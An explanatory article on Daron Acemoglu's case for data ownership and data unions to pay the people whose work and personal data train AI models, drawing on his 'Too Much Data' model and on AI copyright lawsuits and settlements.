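# Daron Acemoglu on data ownership and paying the creators of AI training data

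## Background: training data, copyright and Acemoglu's early work on data prices (to 2022)

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from material people made: books, news articles, photographs, songs and computer code, along with the records people leave when they search, shop or work. Most of those people received nothing for it. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that they should have rights over the material and that the companies using it should pay them. He began with personal data and privacy in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and later extended his argument to writers, artists and employees.

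Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for research on how political institutions form and why some make countries rich while others keep them poor. His other large body of work, much of it with the economist Pascual Restrepo, concerns automation. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which machines take over. Workers as a group keep up only if new tasks appear for them. In *Rethinking AI*, a set of slides from 2023, Acemoglu argued that digital technology has automated work without supplying those new tasks. Both lines of work lead him to the view that politics and bargaining power decide who gains from a technology. In a December 2021 webcast, covered in Nextgov's *Economist Calls for Deeper Examination of AI’s Risks*, he defended the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines, because they "understood very well that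 technology wasn't neutral". He also said the data economy was "empowering companies against their customers".

### Training data, copyright and fair use

Training data is the text, images, recordings and records of behaviour from which an AI model learns. During training, a program predicts some piece of the data, such as the next word of a sentence, compares the prediction with the original, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished model holds mostly statistical patterns, though it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. Training raises copyright questions because the developer has to copy the works to train the model on them.

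Much of the training material was on the open web, where a program could collect it at almost no cost. Paying for it would have meant finding millions of rights holders and agreeing terms with each, and developers believed the law did not require it. Companies collected records of behaviour by offering free search engines, maps and social networks and recording what people did on them. On one reading, the free service was how the companies paid users for that data.

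Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it for a limited time. It covers only expression, so it protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it, and a painting but not its style. US law allows some copying without permission or payment under a doctrine called fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original.

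The law firm Jones Day, in *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025), described whether AI training passes that test as "hotly contested". In May 2025 the Copyright Office wrote that training a general-purpose model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use Amid Major* (2025). A transformative use gives the copied work a new purpose or character, which helps a fair use defence but does not settle it. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Office left the answer to depend on the facts of each case. Authors and AI companies have been fighting over those facts in court.

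Copyright does not protect most personal data, because a location history or a heart-rate record is a set of facts with no legal author. Privacy statutes such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people see or delete some of what a company holds about them, but do not give them a property right they could sell. Most personal data therefore has no legal owner, and whoever collects it controls it. Jones and Tonetti, in *Consumers should own their data*, describe ownership by firms as the usual default in the United States. Two other economists, Beraja and Yuchtman, call property rights over the contested resources in AI "often ill established" and expect litigation and regulation to settle them.

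### Why personal data sells too cheaply

*Too Much Data* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asu Ozdaglar, argues that people accept little for their data partly because data shared by others already reveals information about them. A first version circulated in 2019. Economists have often inferred from people's willingness to hand over data for a free app that they do not much mind losing it. The paper disputes that inference, attributing the low price to the market itself.

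The model has one platform and a number of users. Each user has a "type", a fact about their preferences or behaviour that the platform wants to predict so that it can target advertisements or set prices. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the platform's knowledge of a user by how much data reduces its average squared error in guessing that user's type, and they call this reduction leaked information. Each unit of leaked information is worth 1 to the platform and reduces user *i*'s payoff by *v<sub>i</sub>*, the user's value of privacy. The platform offers each user a price for their data, which the user can accept or reject.

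If each user's data revealed nothing about other users, this market would work well. Users who value their privacy below 1 would sell their data, those who value it above 1 would refuse, and both decisions would be right for society. But because users resemble each other, there is a data externality: one person's data reveals something about friends, neighbours and people of the same age and habits, and so lowers the price those people can get for their own.

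A user who refuses to sell protects only what the others have not already revealed, so the platform needs to pay only for that remainder. In the paper, the price that just persuades user *i* is

$$p_i = v_i\,\frac{(\sigma_i^2 - L_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2 + 1 - L_i}$$

where σ<sub>i</sub>² is the variance of the user's type, a measure of how hard it is to guess unaided, and *L<sub>i</sub>* is what other people's data already reveals. The price falls as *L<sub>i</sub>* rises. *L<sub>i</sub>* in turn never falls when more people sell, so each new seller can only push down the price for the rest. The 1 in the denominator comes from random noise that the model adds to everyone's data. Without noise the formula shrinks to *v<sub>i</sub>*(σ<sub>i</sub>² − *L<sub>i</sub>*), which makes the effect easy to follow with two users.

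Suppose that the two users' types each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Either user's data then reveals 0.9², or 0.81, of the information about the other. The first user values privacy at 0.5 and the second at 2. If both sell, each sale adds only the remaining 0.19 about its seller.

| | First user | Second user | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of privacy | 0.5 | 2 | |
| Revealed by the other's sale | 0.81 | 0.81 | |
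| Added by the user's own sale | 0.19 | 0.19 | |
| Price received | 0.095 | 0.38 | 0.475 |
| Privacy lost | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The platform pays a total of 0.475 for full information on both users, which is worth 2 to it. The users lose privacy that they value at 2.5, so society is worse off by 0.5. Neither user has made a mistake, because the privacy each could have kept by refusing alone was worth only the price they received. An observer who looked only at prices would conclude that the second user values privacy at 0.38, less than a fifth of the true figure. Both users' data together costs the platform less than the 0.5 it would have to pay for the first user's data alone. With the paper's noise included, the prices are about 0.11 and 0.44, and both users still sell.

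The low prices depend on what each user expects the other to do. If each expects the other to refuse, the first would lose 0.5 in privacy by selling, for a payment of 0.095, and the second would lose 2 for a payment of 0.38. Both would therefore refuse, which is also an equilibrium at these prices. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge such cases. They define equilibrium so that the platform sets prices knowing how users will respond, and where more than one response is stable, they select the one that is best for the platform.

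The harm in the example remains without that generous assumption. The platform could offer the first user slightly more than 0.5, which that user would gain from accepting regardless of what the second user does. The platform would then stop buying, because the remaining 0.19 of information about the second user is worth only 0.19 to the platform and would cost 0.38. The second user would receive nothing and still lose 1.62 in privacy.

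The loss arises because the two users value privacy differently. The market fails when people who care little about privacy resemble people who care a great deal about it. In one of the paper's examples, with two communities of ten people each, fairly small correlations between the communities are enough to make the data market a net loss to society. The results also hold when the platform does not know how much each user values privacy, and when nobody knows the exact correlations.

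Acemoglu and colleagues also model competition between two platforms. They find that adding a second platform may raise data prices for some users, because users spread out and fewer people like them are on the same service. But users also want to be on the platform everyone else uses, and splitting them up can leave society worse off than a monopoly would.

Acemoglu used the result in his policy writing. In a VoxEU column, he explained that the data externality arises most easily when people reveal information about their friends and contacts or belong to the same narrow demographic group. In slides from October 2021, he stressed that depressed prices and excessive use of data both "shift surplus from users to platforms" (Acemoglu 2021). *Harms of AI* (Acemoğlu 2023) lists the control of data with automation, inequality and damage to democracy among the possible harms of AI's current path.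 Acemoglu derived the formal result with three co-authors in *Too Much Data*, but using it as a warning about AI companies was his own step.

### Taxes, mediators and closed markets

In the model, a tax on each data sale, set separately for each person, would produce the best outcome. The tax authority would have to know how much each person values privacy and how closely people resemble one another, and Acemoglu and colleagues dismiss the idea as impractical. A uniform tax requires less information but also stops beneficial sales. They can guarantee an improvement only where the market as a whole does more harm than good, in which case a tax high enough to close the market would help. The two-user example is such a case, and ending all sales there avoids a loss to society of 0.5.

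Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a remedy in which everyone gives their data to a trusted mediator, which removes from the sellers' data whatever would reveal something about people who do not wish to sell, and passes on the rest. In the example, the mediator could hand over only the part of the first user's data that has no bearing on the second, 0.19 of the whole. The platform gains 0.19, the first user gives up privacy worth 0.095, and the second loses nothing. The platform learns less about the first user than it would without the mediator, because anyone who knew the first user fully would also know 0.81 of the second. Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless describe the scheme as leaving the platform's knowledge of sellers intact. The scheme also needs a mediator whom everyone trusts completely, a problem they mention but do not try to solve.

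Under mediation, the platform still makes the offers, so the price still covers only the seller's loss and the platform keeps the gain.

The list of remedies does not include giving people ownership of their data, because in the model they already own it. Each can refuse to sell, and nobody can take the data without paying. But the right to refuse is worth little to a person whose neighbours have sold. If the two users in the example could decide together, they would ask for at least 2.5, the platform would offer at most 2, and no sale would take place. In 2023, Acemoglu turned to this kind of collective bargaining, through data unions. The economist Maximilian Kasy also reasons from data externalities to shared control, arguing in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance* for governing data collectively rather than relying on individual rights.

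### A model in which individual ownership works

Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, view individual ownership much more favorably. They start from the fact that any number of firms can use the same data at once without using it up. If a hospital's scans help train one diagnostic program, they could help train every other one too. A firm that owns data has a reason to hoard it, since rivals who had it might drive the firm out of business. Consumers who own their data don't have that fear, so they weigh the loss of privacy against the money and sell to many buyers.

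Jones and Tonetti quantify this in their 2019 working paper. A planner who cared about both output and privacy would share 56 percent of data with other firms. Consumers who own their data sell 49 percent of it, and firms that own it sell 13 percent. When consumers own the data, people's welfare, measured in consumption, is more than 99 percent of what it could be, compared with 93 percent when firms own it. A ban on data sales lowers this to about 40 percent. Jones and Tonetti offer these figures as illustrations, not estimates for the US economy, but the ranking holds for most of the values they try. Where firm ownership does better, the difference is less than one percent.

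*Too Much Data* describes conditions under which closing data markets helps, while Jones and Tonetti find that banning data sales would be disastrous. The results differ mostly because the assumptions do. Jones and Tonetti model a single representative consumer, so people who care little about privacy cannot expose people who care a lot. A person's privacy suffers only from the use of that person's own data. The intermediary that buys data earns no profit, so no powerful buyer holds the price down, and firms cannot use data to charge some customers more than others. Their finding that consumer ownership works well therefore applies to an economy without the data externality. Even in *Too Much Data*, the market is efficient when all users are alike and place either a low or a very high value on privacy.

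*Too Much Data* leaves out the gain from many firms using the same records, which is the main effect in the other model. Neither result refutes the other. In the 2021 webcast, Acemoglu wanted stronger privacy rules and data "more available to competing companies", and according to Nextgov he said that neither problem could be solved without the other.

Both papers concern personal data, and *Too Much Data* is specifically about privacy. In its model, people who sell their data lose something because a platform knows them better. A novelist has usually published her book hoping strangers will read it, and the harm she fears from AI training is a lost licence fee or competition from cheap substitutes, neither of which is in the model. The platform also profits by predicting the people whose data it holds, whereas a company that trains a language model on a novel has no interest in predicting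 the novelist. A single author may well be in a weak position because a developer can train on thousands of similar books instead, but the theorems are about leaked information, not substitution between works, and do not establish this.

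## Data unions and property rights in data (2023)

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue from a thousand years of economic history that new technology makes most people better off only when they have the power to claim a share of the gains. The book ends with remedies that, according to The Irish Times (2023), include giving individuals ownership rights over their data, strengthening privacy protection, breaking up the largest technology companies, taxing digital advertising, and shifting taxes from labour to capital.

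In *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from the book, Acemoglu and Johnson object to data "centralized in the hands of unaccountable companies and governments" that use it to disempower people, but not to data collection itself. Acemoglu's earlier theory described data markets so harmful that closing them would help. Here he and Johnson would leave the markets open and change who controls the data.

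In June 2023 they presented the ownership proposal in a New York Times article, which Khaleej Times reprinted. They called on Congress to "assert individual ownership rights" over the data behind AI systems. In return for the data, they wanted companies to work on problems that communities choose and to make workers more productive. A few weeks earlier, in an article about the Hollywood writers' strike, they had proposed data unions, organisations that bargain collectively over the use of, and payment for, their members' data.

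### Lanier and Weyl's proposal

The idea of a data union goes back to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and writer, and Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft. Lanier argued in a 2013 book that people should be paid for their posts and other contributions to online culture. In 2018 Lanier, Weyl and three co-authors published *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, which called for data unions. Lanier and Weyl then wrote *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* for business readers, proposing intermediaries to represent large groups of people in dealings with technology companies.

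They treat posting, tagging and searching as work that only a handful of large platforms buy. An essay in ProMarket making this case suggests that the platforms' buying power may be holding the wage for such work at zero. Trade unions arose under similar conditions. The essay also concedes that trade unions caused strikes and rigidities, and may have gained market power of their own.

Lanier and Weyl start from unpaid work and Acemoglu started from the data externality, but all three conclude that people who sell their data individually will get too little for it. Lanier and Weyl each wrote an endorsement for *Power and Progress*.

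### How a data union would work

In their strike article, Acemoglu and Johnson describe who might join a data union but not how it would run. Freedman's law review article *Data Unions* (2023) gives a fuller design for a union covering consumers' personal data. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) extends the idea to journalists, researchers and artists. Prewitt works at RadicalxChange, an organisation Weyl founded.

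In a union of photographers, for example, each member would deposit pictures with the union or give it the right to license them. In Freedman's design, data goes to the union before any company can have it, so companies have to ask the union for access. The members elect leaders and set general policy. They might let medical researchers use their pictures for free but refuse companies that make image generators.

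The union then negotiates one contract with each AI company, replacing the standard terms that thousands of photographers would otherwise accept individually. Vincent and colleagues expect the negotiations to cover what a company may build with the data, what it must report about how it uses the data, and what it will pay.

The union collects the money, deducts its costs and divides the rest. Equal shares are simple, but a photographer who supplied ten thousand pictures would hardly accept the same payment as one who supplied ten. Paying by contribution requires an estimate of how much each picture improved the model, and Vincent and colleagues want more research into such estimates. Freedman does not want data unions to pay members. He fears that payment would tempt people to hand over more personal data, when the union is meant to give them control over it. His worry makes sense for location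 records, but much less for photographs taken to be sold.

If the talks fail, the union withholds its members' pictures. That threat works only if the members have a legal right to refuse and the company cannot get the same pictures another way. Vincent and colleagues therefore advise creators to publish and license their work in ways that stop companies from obtaining it indirectly for training. Even a successful boycott affects only future training. A company that has already copied the pictures keeps the model it trained on them unless a court order or a statute prevents it, which is a good reason to combine data unions with lawsuits, as Acemoglu and Johnson do.

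### The writers' strike

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike against the studios in May 2023. AI was one of the disputed issues. In *The writers’ strike is partly about AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson asked whether the studios would use AI to replace writers or whether it could "remain a tool under the control of workers". They thought trying to stop the technology would be a mistake. They proposed public funding for tools that complement workers, limits on workplace surveillance, and replacing payroll taxes with taxes on corporate profits.

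Their fourth proposal was voluntary data unions for "anyone who puts images on the internet", from professional agencies to people with family photographs. They wanted lawsuits to stop AI companies from using such images without permission, and said that in many instances the practice was "blatant and outrageous copyright violation". This was their own legal judgement, as the courts had not yet settled the question.

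The strike ended in September 2023. Under the new agreement, a writer may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require writers to use it. AI output does not count as literary or source material, so a studio cannot use a machine-written draft to reduce a writer's credit. Studios must also tell writers when material they hand over came from AI. The two sides settled nothing on AI training, and writers won no payment for training data. The guild reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts breaks the agreement or the law.

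Acemoglu has nevertheless cited the guild as a model for data. In *Interview with Daron Acemoglu*, Pagano asked him whether people should own their data and earn money from it. Acemoglu replied that data markets need an intermediary like the guild, which protects creative artists and "induces a type of collective ownership". The comparison is loose, because the studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission. The writers got their AI terms because they could stop work together and the studios needed new scripts. Their example is better evidence for the value of bargaining power than for that of property rights. Data unions would have somewhat less of that power, because photographers who withheld new pictures would still leave billions of old ones online.

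### Property rights in the Senate testimony

Acemoglu brought the ownership proposal to the US Senate on 8 November 2023, at a hearing on the philosophy of AI. In his *Written Testimony* (2023), he offered six policy ideas. The third was a working market for data, which Congress could support by giving workers and citizens property rights over the data they produce.

He argued that generative AI has taken its present form partly because developers can use "freely available data with few constraints". Elsewhere in the testimony he described the kind of tool he would prefer, one that helps an electrician diagnose a rare fault using what others learned from similar cases. The open web probably holds few good records of such repairs, so somebody would have to pay electricians to make them.

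Acemoglu also told the senators that free data discourages companies from investing in better data. A company that pays for careful records has higher costs than a rival that takes what it finds online. In the interview he blamed low-quality data for some of the models' "hallucinations", the false statements they present as fact. He believed property rights would give companies a basis for investing in higher-quality data.

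Acemoglu's remaining reason was that property rights in data might make businesses built on targeted advertising less dominant. Platforms that rely on such advertising earn more the longer people stay, and they collect personal data to target the advertisements. He proposed a separate tax on digital advertising for much the same purpose.

He offered little evidence for any of this. His only citation for data markets was Lanier and Weyl's *Blueprint*, which is a proposal. Whether data ownership would lead to pro-worker AI, meaning AI that makes human skill more valuable, is especially uncertain. A company could buy the electricians' repair records and use them to build a tool that guides electricians, or one that lets untrained workers replace them. Paying for the records does not determine which tool the company builds. To insist on the first, the electricians would need the power to refuse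 the use of their records for the second.

Data rights are missing from the policy memo Acemoglu had published two months earlier. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023), in *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, recommended five federal policies:

- equal tax rates on employing workers and on owning equipment or algorithms
- limits on workplace surveillance
- more money for research on AI that complements workers
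- a centre of AI expertise within government
- expert advice on which AI tools public schools and health programmes should adopt

Acemoglu and Johnson had already proposed data unions that spring when they wrote the memo with David Autor, a labour economist at MIT. In 2023, Acemoglu supported data ownership alone or with Johnson, but the three economists had not yet endorsed it together. By April 2026, discussions with Autor included it too. The Singju Post (2026), introducing a transcript of their interview with the television host Jon Stewart, lists data property rights among the pro-worker policies they discussed.

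### Ownership without bargaining

In the two-user example based on *Too Much Data*, a new property right would change nothing, because both users already own their data and still receive only 0.475 for privacy they value at 2.5. A union of the two would refuse to sell, because the platform would gain only 2, less than the 2.5 they would lose.

The union would not sell the first user's data alone either. That data is worth 1.81 to the platform, but selling it would cost the pair 2.12 because it also reveals 0.81 of the information about the second user.

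Refusing is the right decision here, though it leaves both users with no income from their data. A union can raise its members' pay only where their data is worth more to the platform than their privacy is to them. Suppose the second user values privacy at 0.8 instead of 2.

| | Second user values privacy at 2 | Second user values privacy at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy lost if both sell | 2.5 | 1.3 |
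| Platform's gain | 2 | 2 |
| Total paid to separate sellers | 0.475 | 0.247 |
| Total paid to a union | No sale | Between 1.3 and 2 |

With the lower value of privacy, the platform gets the data with or without a union, and the union moves at least 1.05 from the platform to the users. These figures come from extending the model in *Too Much Data*, and Acemoglu did not publish them. Even in the original case, a union could sell filtered data, as the paper's trusted mediator would, and bargain for part of the gain that the platform would otherwise keep.

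Acemoglu reached a similar conclusion. He told Pagano that "individual property rights do not work", partly because dealing with billions of separate sellers would cost too much and partly because much data is easy to replace. Anyone can recognise a cat, so a platform can play one group of users off against another and drive the price down. This is hard to reconcile with his call in June 2023 for individual ownership, unless he sees individual rights as something a union would pool. His citation of Lanier and Weyl in the Senate testimony fits that reading, but he did not mention data unions there.

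The same reasoning seems to apply to creative work, although Acemoglu's example is about recognising cats and extending it to books is an inference. If a developer trains a model on a million novels, and each doubling of the library adds the same amount to the model's value, then adding or removing one novel makes almost no difference. If the developer paid each author only for what their own novel adds to the full library, all million authors together would receive about 7 percent of the library's value. They could ask for far more if they sold their novels as a single seller.

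A union that included only some of the authors would have less power than its size suggests. If half of them withdrew their novels, the developer would lose one doubling out of about twenty, or 5 percent of the value. If 90 percent withdrew, it would lose about 17 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumption about doublings, but the pattern holds whenever each additional book adds less value than the last. Authors whose work has few substitutes have more power. For example, a developer that wants this morning's news from a particular city may have only one or two newspapers to choose from.

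### Non-members, antitrust law and recruitment

A company that cannot agree terms with a data union can turn to people outside it. Freedman illustrates this with two neighbours who lead similar lives. One belongs to a union that guards location data closely, while the other's union gives it to anyone who asks. A company can work out much about the first neighbour from the second's movements. Freedman proposes organising such unions by place, so that the same rules apply to everyone in a neighbourhood or city. That could work for location data, but it would give up the voluntary membership that Acemoglu and Johnson had in mind.

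Geography gives novelists no leverage, because if American authors refuse a developer, it can use foreign books, out-of-copyright books, and books whose authors permit free use. Vincent and colleagues want a coalition of the major unions, journalism, academia and new grassroots groups that is broad enough to leave developers few alternatives. Even that coalition would be weakest where older or foreign work serves equally well.

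Breadth also creates a legal problem. American law lets employees bargain together over wages, but it generally treats freelance writers and photographers as separate businesses, and competing businesses that agree on prices can be prosecuted for price fixing. Vincent and colleagues think legal concerns may be the most basic obstacle, because creators who fear an antitrust case will not organise. They ask the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to publish a "safe harbor", a rule stating which joint ventures are lawful. They say US states may also be able to shield such ventures from federal antitrust law.

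The argument for an exemption is that where a few companies can dictate the price of data, a union of sellers may bring it closer to what the data is worth. But a union can also misuse its power, and Vincent and colleagues admit that collective action could produce an unhealthy "labor cartel". In the example with the lower value of privacy, a union that held out for more than 2 would block a sale that benefits the two sides by 0.7 in total. A safe harbour would therefore need limits, such as a right for members to leave or to license their work separately, though either would weaken the union's threat to withhold data.

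Recruiting members may be harder still. Each member's share of the proceeds is likely to be small, and non-members may benefit from higher prices without paying dues. Vincent and colleagues suggest starting with existing groups, such as professional bodies and unions in medicine, journalism and academia. They also recommend forming data intermediaries around kinds of data that companies have not yet collected on a large scale, including detailed genetic records and signals from brain implants. Even a small union could bargain from the start, because companies would have no existing stock of such data to use instead.

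Creators who already have something like a data union are therefore in the best position to form one. The Writers Guild had decades of experience with contracts and strikes when it negotiated over AI. People who post family photographs, whom Acemoglu and Johnson also want to organise, have no such experience, and few of them depend on the pictures for a living.

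## Copyright and "expertise theft" (2024 to early 2026)

The White House issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the European Union agreed on its AI Act that December. Acemoglu expected neither to change the industry much. In February 2024 the online magazine The Signal introduced an interview with him by summarising his complaint that both sets of rules list privacy and copyright as concerns, but neither limits the data companies may collect. Companies could go on gathering purchase records, posts, photographs and copyrighted works without asking or paying the people they came from. Investors back start-ups that might dominate a market, and the company with the most data has the best chance of doing so. As long as data is free, every developer has a reason to collect as much as it can.

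Acemoglu was right that neither set of rules made anyone pay, but he slightly understated the EU's limits on the use of data. Under a 2019 directive, European rights holders can reserve their works from commercial data mining, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those reservations. But a novelist who reserves her books still earns nothing from AI companies, and the option does not protect writers who have never heard of it. The American order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had no such rule.

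### The expertise theft proposal

Two years after the interview, Acemoglu proposed a remedy with David Autor and Simon Johnson in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). They sort new technologies into five kinds by how they affect the value of human skill. The first kind makes workers better at tasks they already do, and the second does the same for machines. The third, automation, moves tasks from people to machines. The fourth lets people with less training do work that used to require an expert. The fifth creates new tasks for people, and the economists consider only this kind unambiguously pro-worker.

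They list nine policy directions. The eighth, "Discouraging expertise theft", fills three paragraphs. They argue that intellectual property law, designed for an earlier era, offers little protection against industrial-scale harvesting of expertise. AI companies copy websites, newspapers, videos and blogs, recombine the material statistically, and sell access to the result. Authors, journalists, artists, musicians and translators get no payment and have no control.

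The complaint also covers employees whose work never appears on the web. Companies increasingly train AI models on the performance of their best staff. "Few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them", Acemoglu and colleagues write, yet employees do this when a company uses their expertise to build an automated system.

Despite the word "theft", they do not claim that all AI training steals intellectual property. They also reject the opposite view, which they say the AI industry now widely assumes, that creators should receive nothing for work that machines could use to imitate and compete with them. Many positions fall between these two, including a fee of one cent a book and a right to refuse training altogether.

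They compare the present to the era of Napster, the file-sharing service that from 1999 let people copy one another's music for free. Technology had outpaced the law, at creators' expense. In their April 2026 interview with Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post, Autor added that the music industry survived because services such as Spotify now pay royalties, though small ones. Acemoglu noted that consumers did the copying then, whereas today it is "the most powerful corporations humanity has seen".

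The comparison is imperfect because American courts shut Napster down in 2001 under ordinary copyright law, which already forbade sharing whole songs. The record companies needed enforcement and a legal service that people would pay for, not a new right. In AI training, the right itself is in dispute. Payment is also harder to calculate. Spotify can count how often people play a song, but a language model's answer may draw on millions of works at once. Autor said people at Google know how to pay for each reuse and lack only the incentive, but he did not describe the method.

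Acemoglu and colleagues argue that legal ownership of expertise would have three benefits. People would have more control over how others use what they know. Human knowledge would be less of a commodity that any company can buy cheaply from a machine. People would also still have a reason to acquire skills and create new work, because they could expect to profit from doing so.

The argument about incentives, the traditional case for copyright, works well for a photographer who will keep producing pictures that developers want, but less well for an apprentice translator. By the time she is good at the job, models will have learned from older translators. Whether she should train at all depends on whether clients will still need her, and paying the older translators does not change that.

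Acemoglu and colleagues leave most other details open. They want "legal frameworks that support workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output", but they do not say who would hold the right when a reporter writes for a newspaper, or whether it would cover only the article or also the reporter's methods, which copyright has never protected. They also do not say whether the holder could refuse to let a company use the work or only claim a fee, who would set the fee, or how anyone would find out what a company had trained on. At the paper's launch, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap* (2026), Johnson spoke of creating new markets around worker voice and the ownership of expertise and data, which suggests licensing at negotiated prices more than a ban.

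### Copyright as a fight over AI's gains

Acemoglu and his co-authors are concerned with how copying affects incomes, whereas copyright cases usually depend on whether the copying was allowed. Suppose a model trained on a million books is very valuable to its users. If developers can train for free, they keep that value or pass it on to customers through lower prices. If they need permission, the books' authors can bargain for a share, though the model may be equally good either way.

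Autor explained this to Stewart with an analogy he credited to Maximilian Kasy. European lords fenced off common land and farmed it for themselves, perhaps more efficiently, but the people who had lived off it were ruined. In this analogy, AI companies are enclosing the internet. Autor admitted that the original works are still available, unlike the fenced land. But creators lose customers because their own work now competes with them: "you never thought your artwork was going to compete with you".

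In American law, that complaint falls under the fourth factor of the fair use test, the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco, ruling two days apart, disagreed about how this factor applies to AI.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Record of Record's summary, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but refused to excuse the company's pirated copies. The writers had argued that AI models would flood the market with competing books. Alsup answered that they might as well complain about schools teaching children to write. Under his ruling, a developer can buy one copy of a novel, scan it and train on it, and the novelist earns only the royalty on that sale, or nothing if the copy was second-hand.

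Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schools in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models. A person who learns from a book might write a few of their own, but a model can quickly produce an endless number. Chhabria thought this "market dilution" would make training without permission illegal in many cases. He still ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had offered almost no evidence of dilution. His decision bound only those thirteen authors.

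Chhabria's reasoning is close to the economists' objection to machines that imitate and compete with creators, but it would protect some creators more than others. A writer of formulaic romances could probably show that AI novels were taking her readers, while the biographer of an obscure composer would have more trouble showing this, however useful his book had been in training.

Both judges rejected a simpler argument, that authors had lost the fees they could have charged for a training licence. The argument is circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law already entitles her to charge one. Acemoglu's proposal would need a statute to create that entitlement. One option is a learnright, a right to license works for AI training that is separate from copyright.

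### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic settled the dispute over pirated books in *Bartz* before trial for $1.5 billion, and another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the settlement pays about $3,000 per work, four times the statutory minimum of $750 for ordinary infringement. The law allows up to $150,000 per work, and some authors objected that the payment was too low. The court answered that a trial might have left them with nothing, and that an enormous verdict might not have survived an appeal.

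Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) records that rights holders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works. After lawyers' fees of about $102 million, the settlement leaves a little under $3,200 for each claimed work, before other costs. Authors usually have to share this payment with their publishers. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced a first instalment of about 70 percent for the week of 23 November 2026.

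The $3,000 reflects what a company risks by downloading books from pirate sites, rather than the price of training on a book. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that bought its books would not have to pay it. Anthropic told the court that none of its commercially released models was trained on either of the two pirated collections. The authors gave up claims over the acquisition and copying of their books up to 25 August 2025, but kept any claims over what the models produce. Anthropic gained no licence for the future.

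The settlement is more encouraging for Acemoglu as an example of bargaining. Few of these authors could have afforded to sue alone. A class action includes everyone eligible who doesn't opt out, so it avoids the recruiting problem that data unions face. Owners claimed 91 percent of the eligible works, while Writer Beware cites estimates that the average claim rate for class actions is below 10 percent.

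But a class action begins after the copying is done, and its members cannot withhold their books or tell a company what to build. It also favors people who register their work. A book qualified only if its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time, which is one reason the list is far shorter than the seven million-plus pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded. Most people who post photographs or write blogs never register anything. Without registration they would have to prove an actual loss, and for one picture among billions that loss is probably too small to justify paying a lawyer.

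*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint included long passages of its articles that ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word, and it argued that people who can read its journalism in a chatbot have less reason to subscribe. Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed in April 2025. Copied passages are much better evidence of lost sales than a general fear of competition, but a developer can largely prevent such copying with filters, without paying to train on the articles.

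### When the employer owns the work

Any damages the *Times* wins will go to the newspaper, and its reporters will receive a share only if their contracts provide one. Under American law, the employer is normally the legal author of whatever an employee writes as part of the job. The same rule applies to a call centre's scripts or an engineering firm's manuals. Much of what experienced workers know, such as the order in which a mechanic checks a faulty engine, falls outside copyright.

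For a long time, the employer's keeping the work mattered less than it might seem, because workers could take their skill to a competitor and the employer had to keep paying for it. A company that can train a model on thousands of recorded jobs may acquire the skill along with the work. Autor told Stewart that call centre jobs could disappear much faster than truck driving jobs, because companies do not have to replace a fleet of vehicles first.

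Giving each employee a right over recordings of their own work would run into much the same difficulty as individual data ownership, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a company employs 100 technicians who each earn $20,000 a year more than an untrained worker would, and who expect to keep that premium for ten more years. Recordings of any ten technicians are enough to build a system that lets untrained workers do the job, and once other employers have it too, the premium disappears everywhere. Ignoring interest, the 100 technicians lose $20 million.

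The company needs only ten of the 100 technicians to consent. A technician who expects enough colleagues to sell gains nothing by refusing, so she would take almost any offer. Even if each of the ten sellers believed the plan depended on her, she would ask for $200,000, and the company would pay $2 million in total to save $20 million in wages. The other 90 technicians would get nothing.

A union of all 100 would ask for at least $20 million. If the system only lowered wages, the company could not gain by paying that much, so there would be no deal. If it also made repairs faster, adding $5 million in value, the two sides could agree on a price between $20 million and $25 million. Collective ownership would thus discourage automation that only moves money from workers to the company, but still allow automation that adds value. Acemoglu and colleagues say in a footnote that companies can use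 automation to weaken workers' bargaining power without any gain in output, but they do not connect such automation to expertise theft.

The union's position would be weaker if the company could buy recordings from technicians abroad. The position might also be too strong, since $20 million that goes to protecting an existing premium does not reach customers as lower prices.

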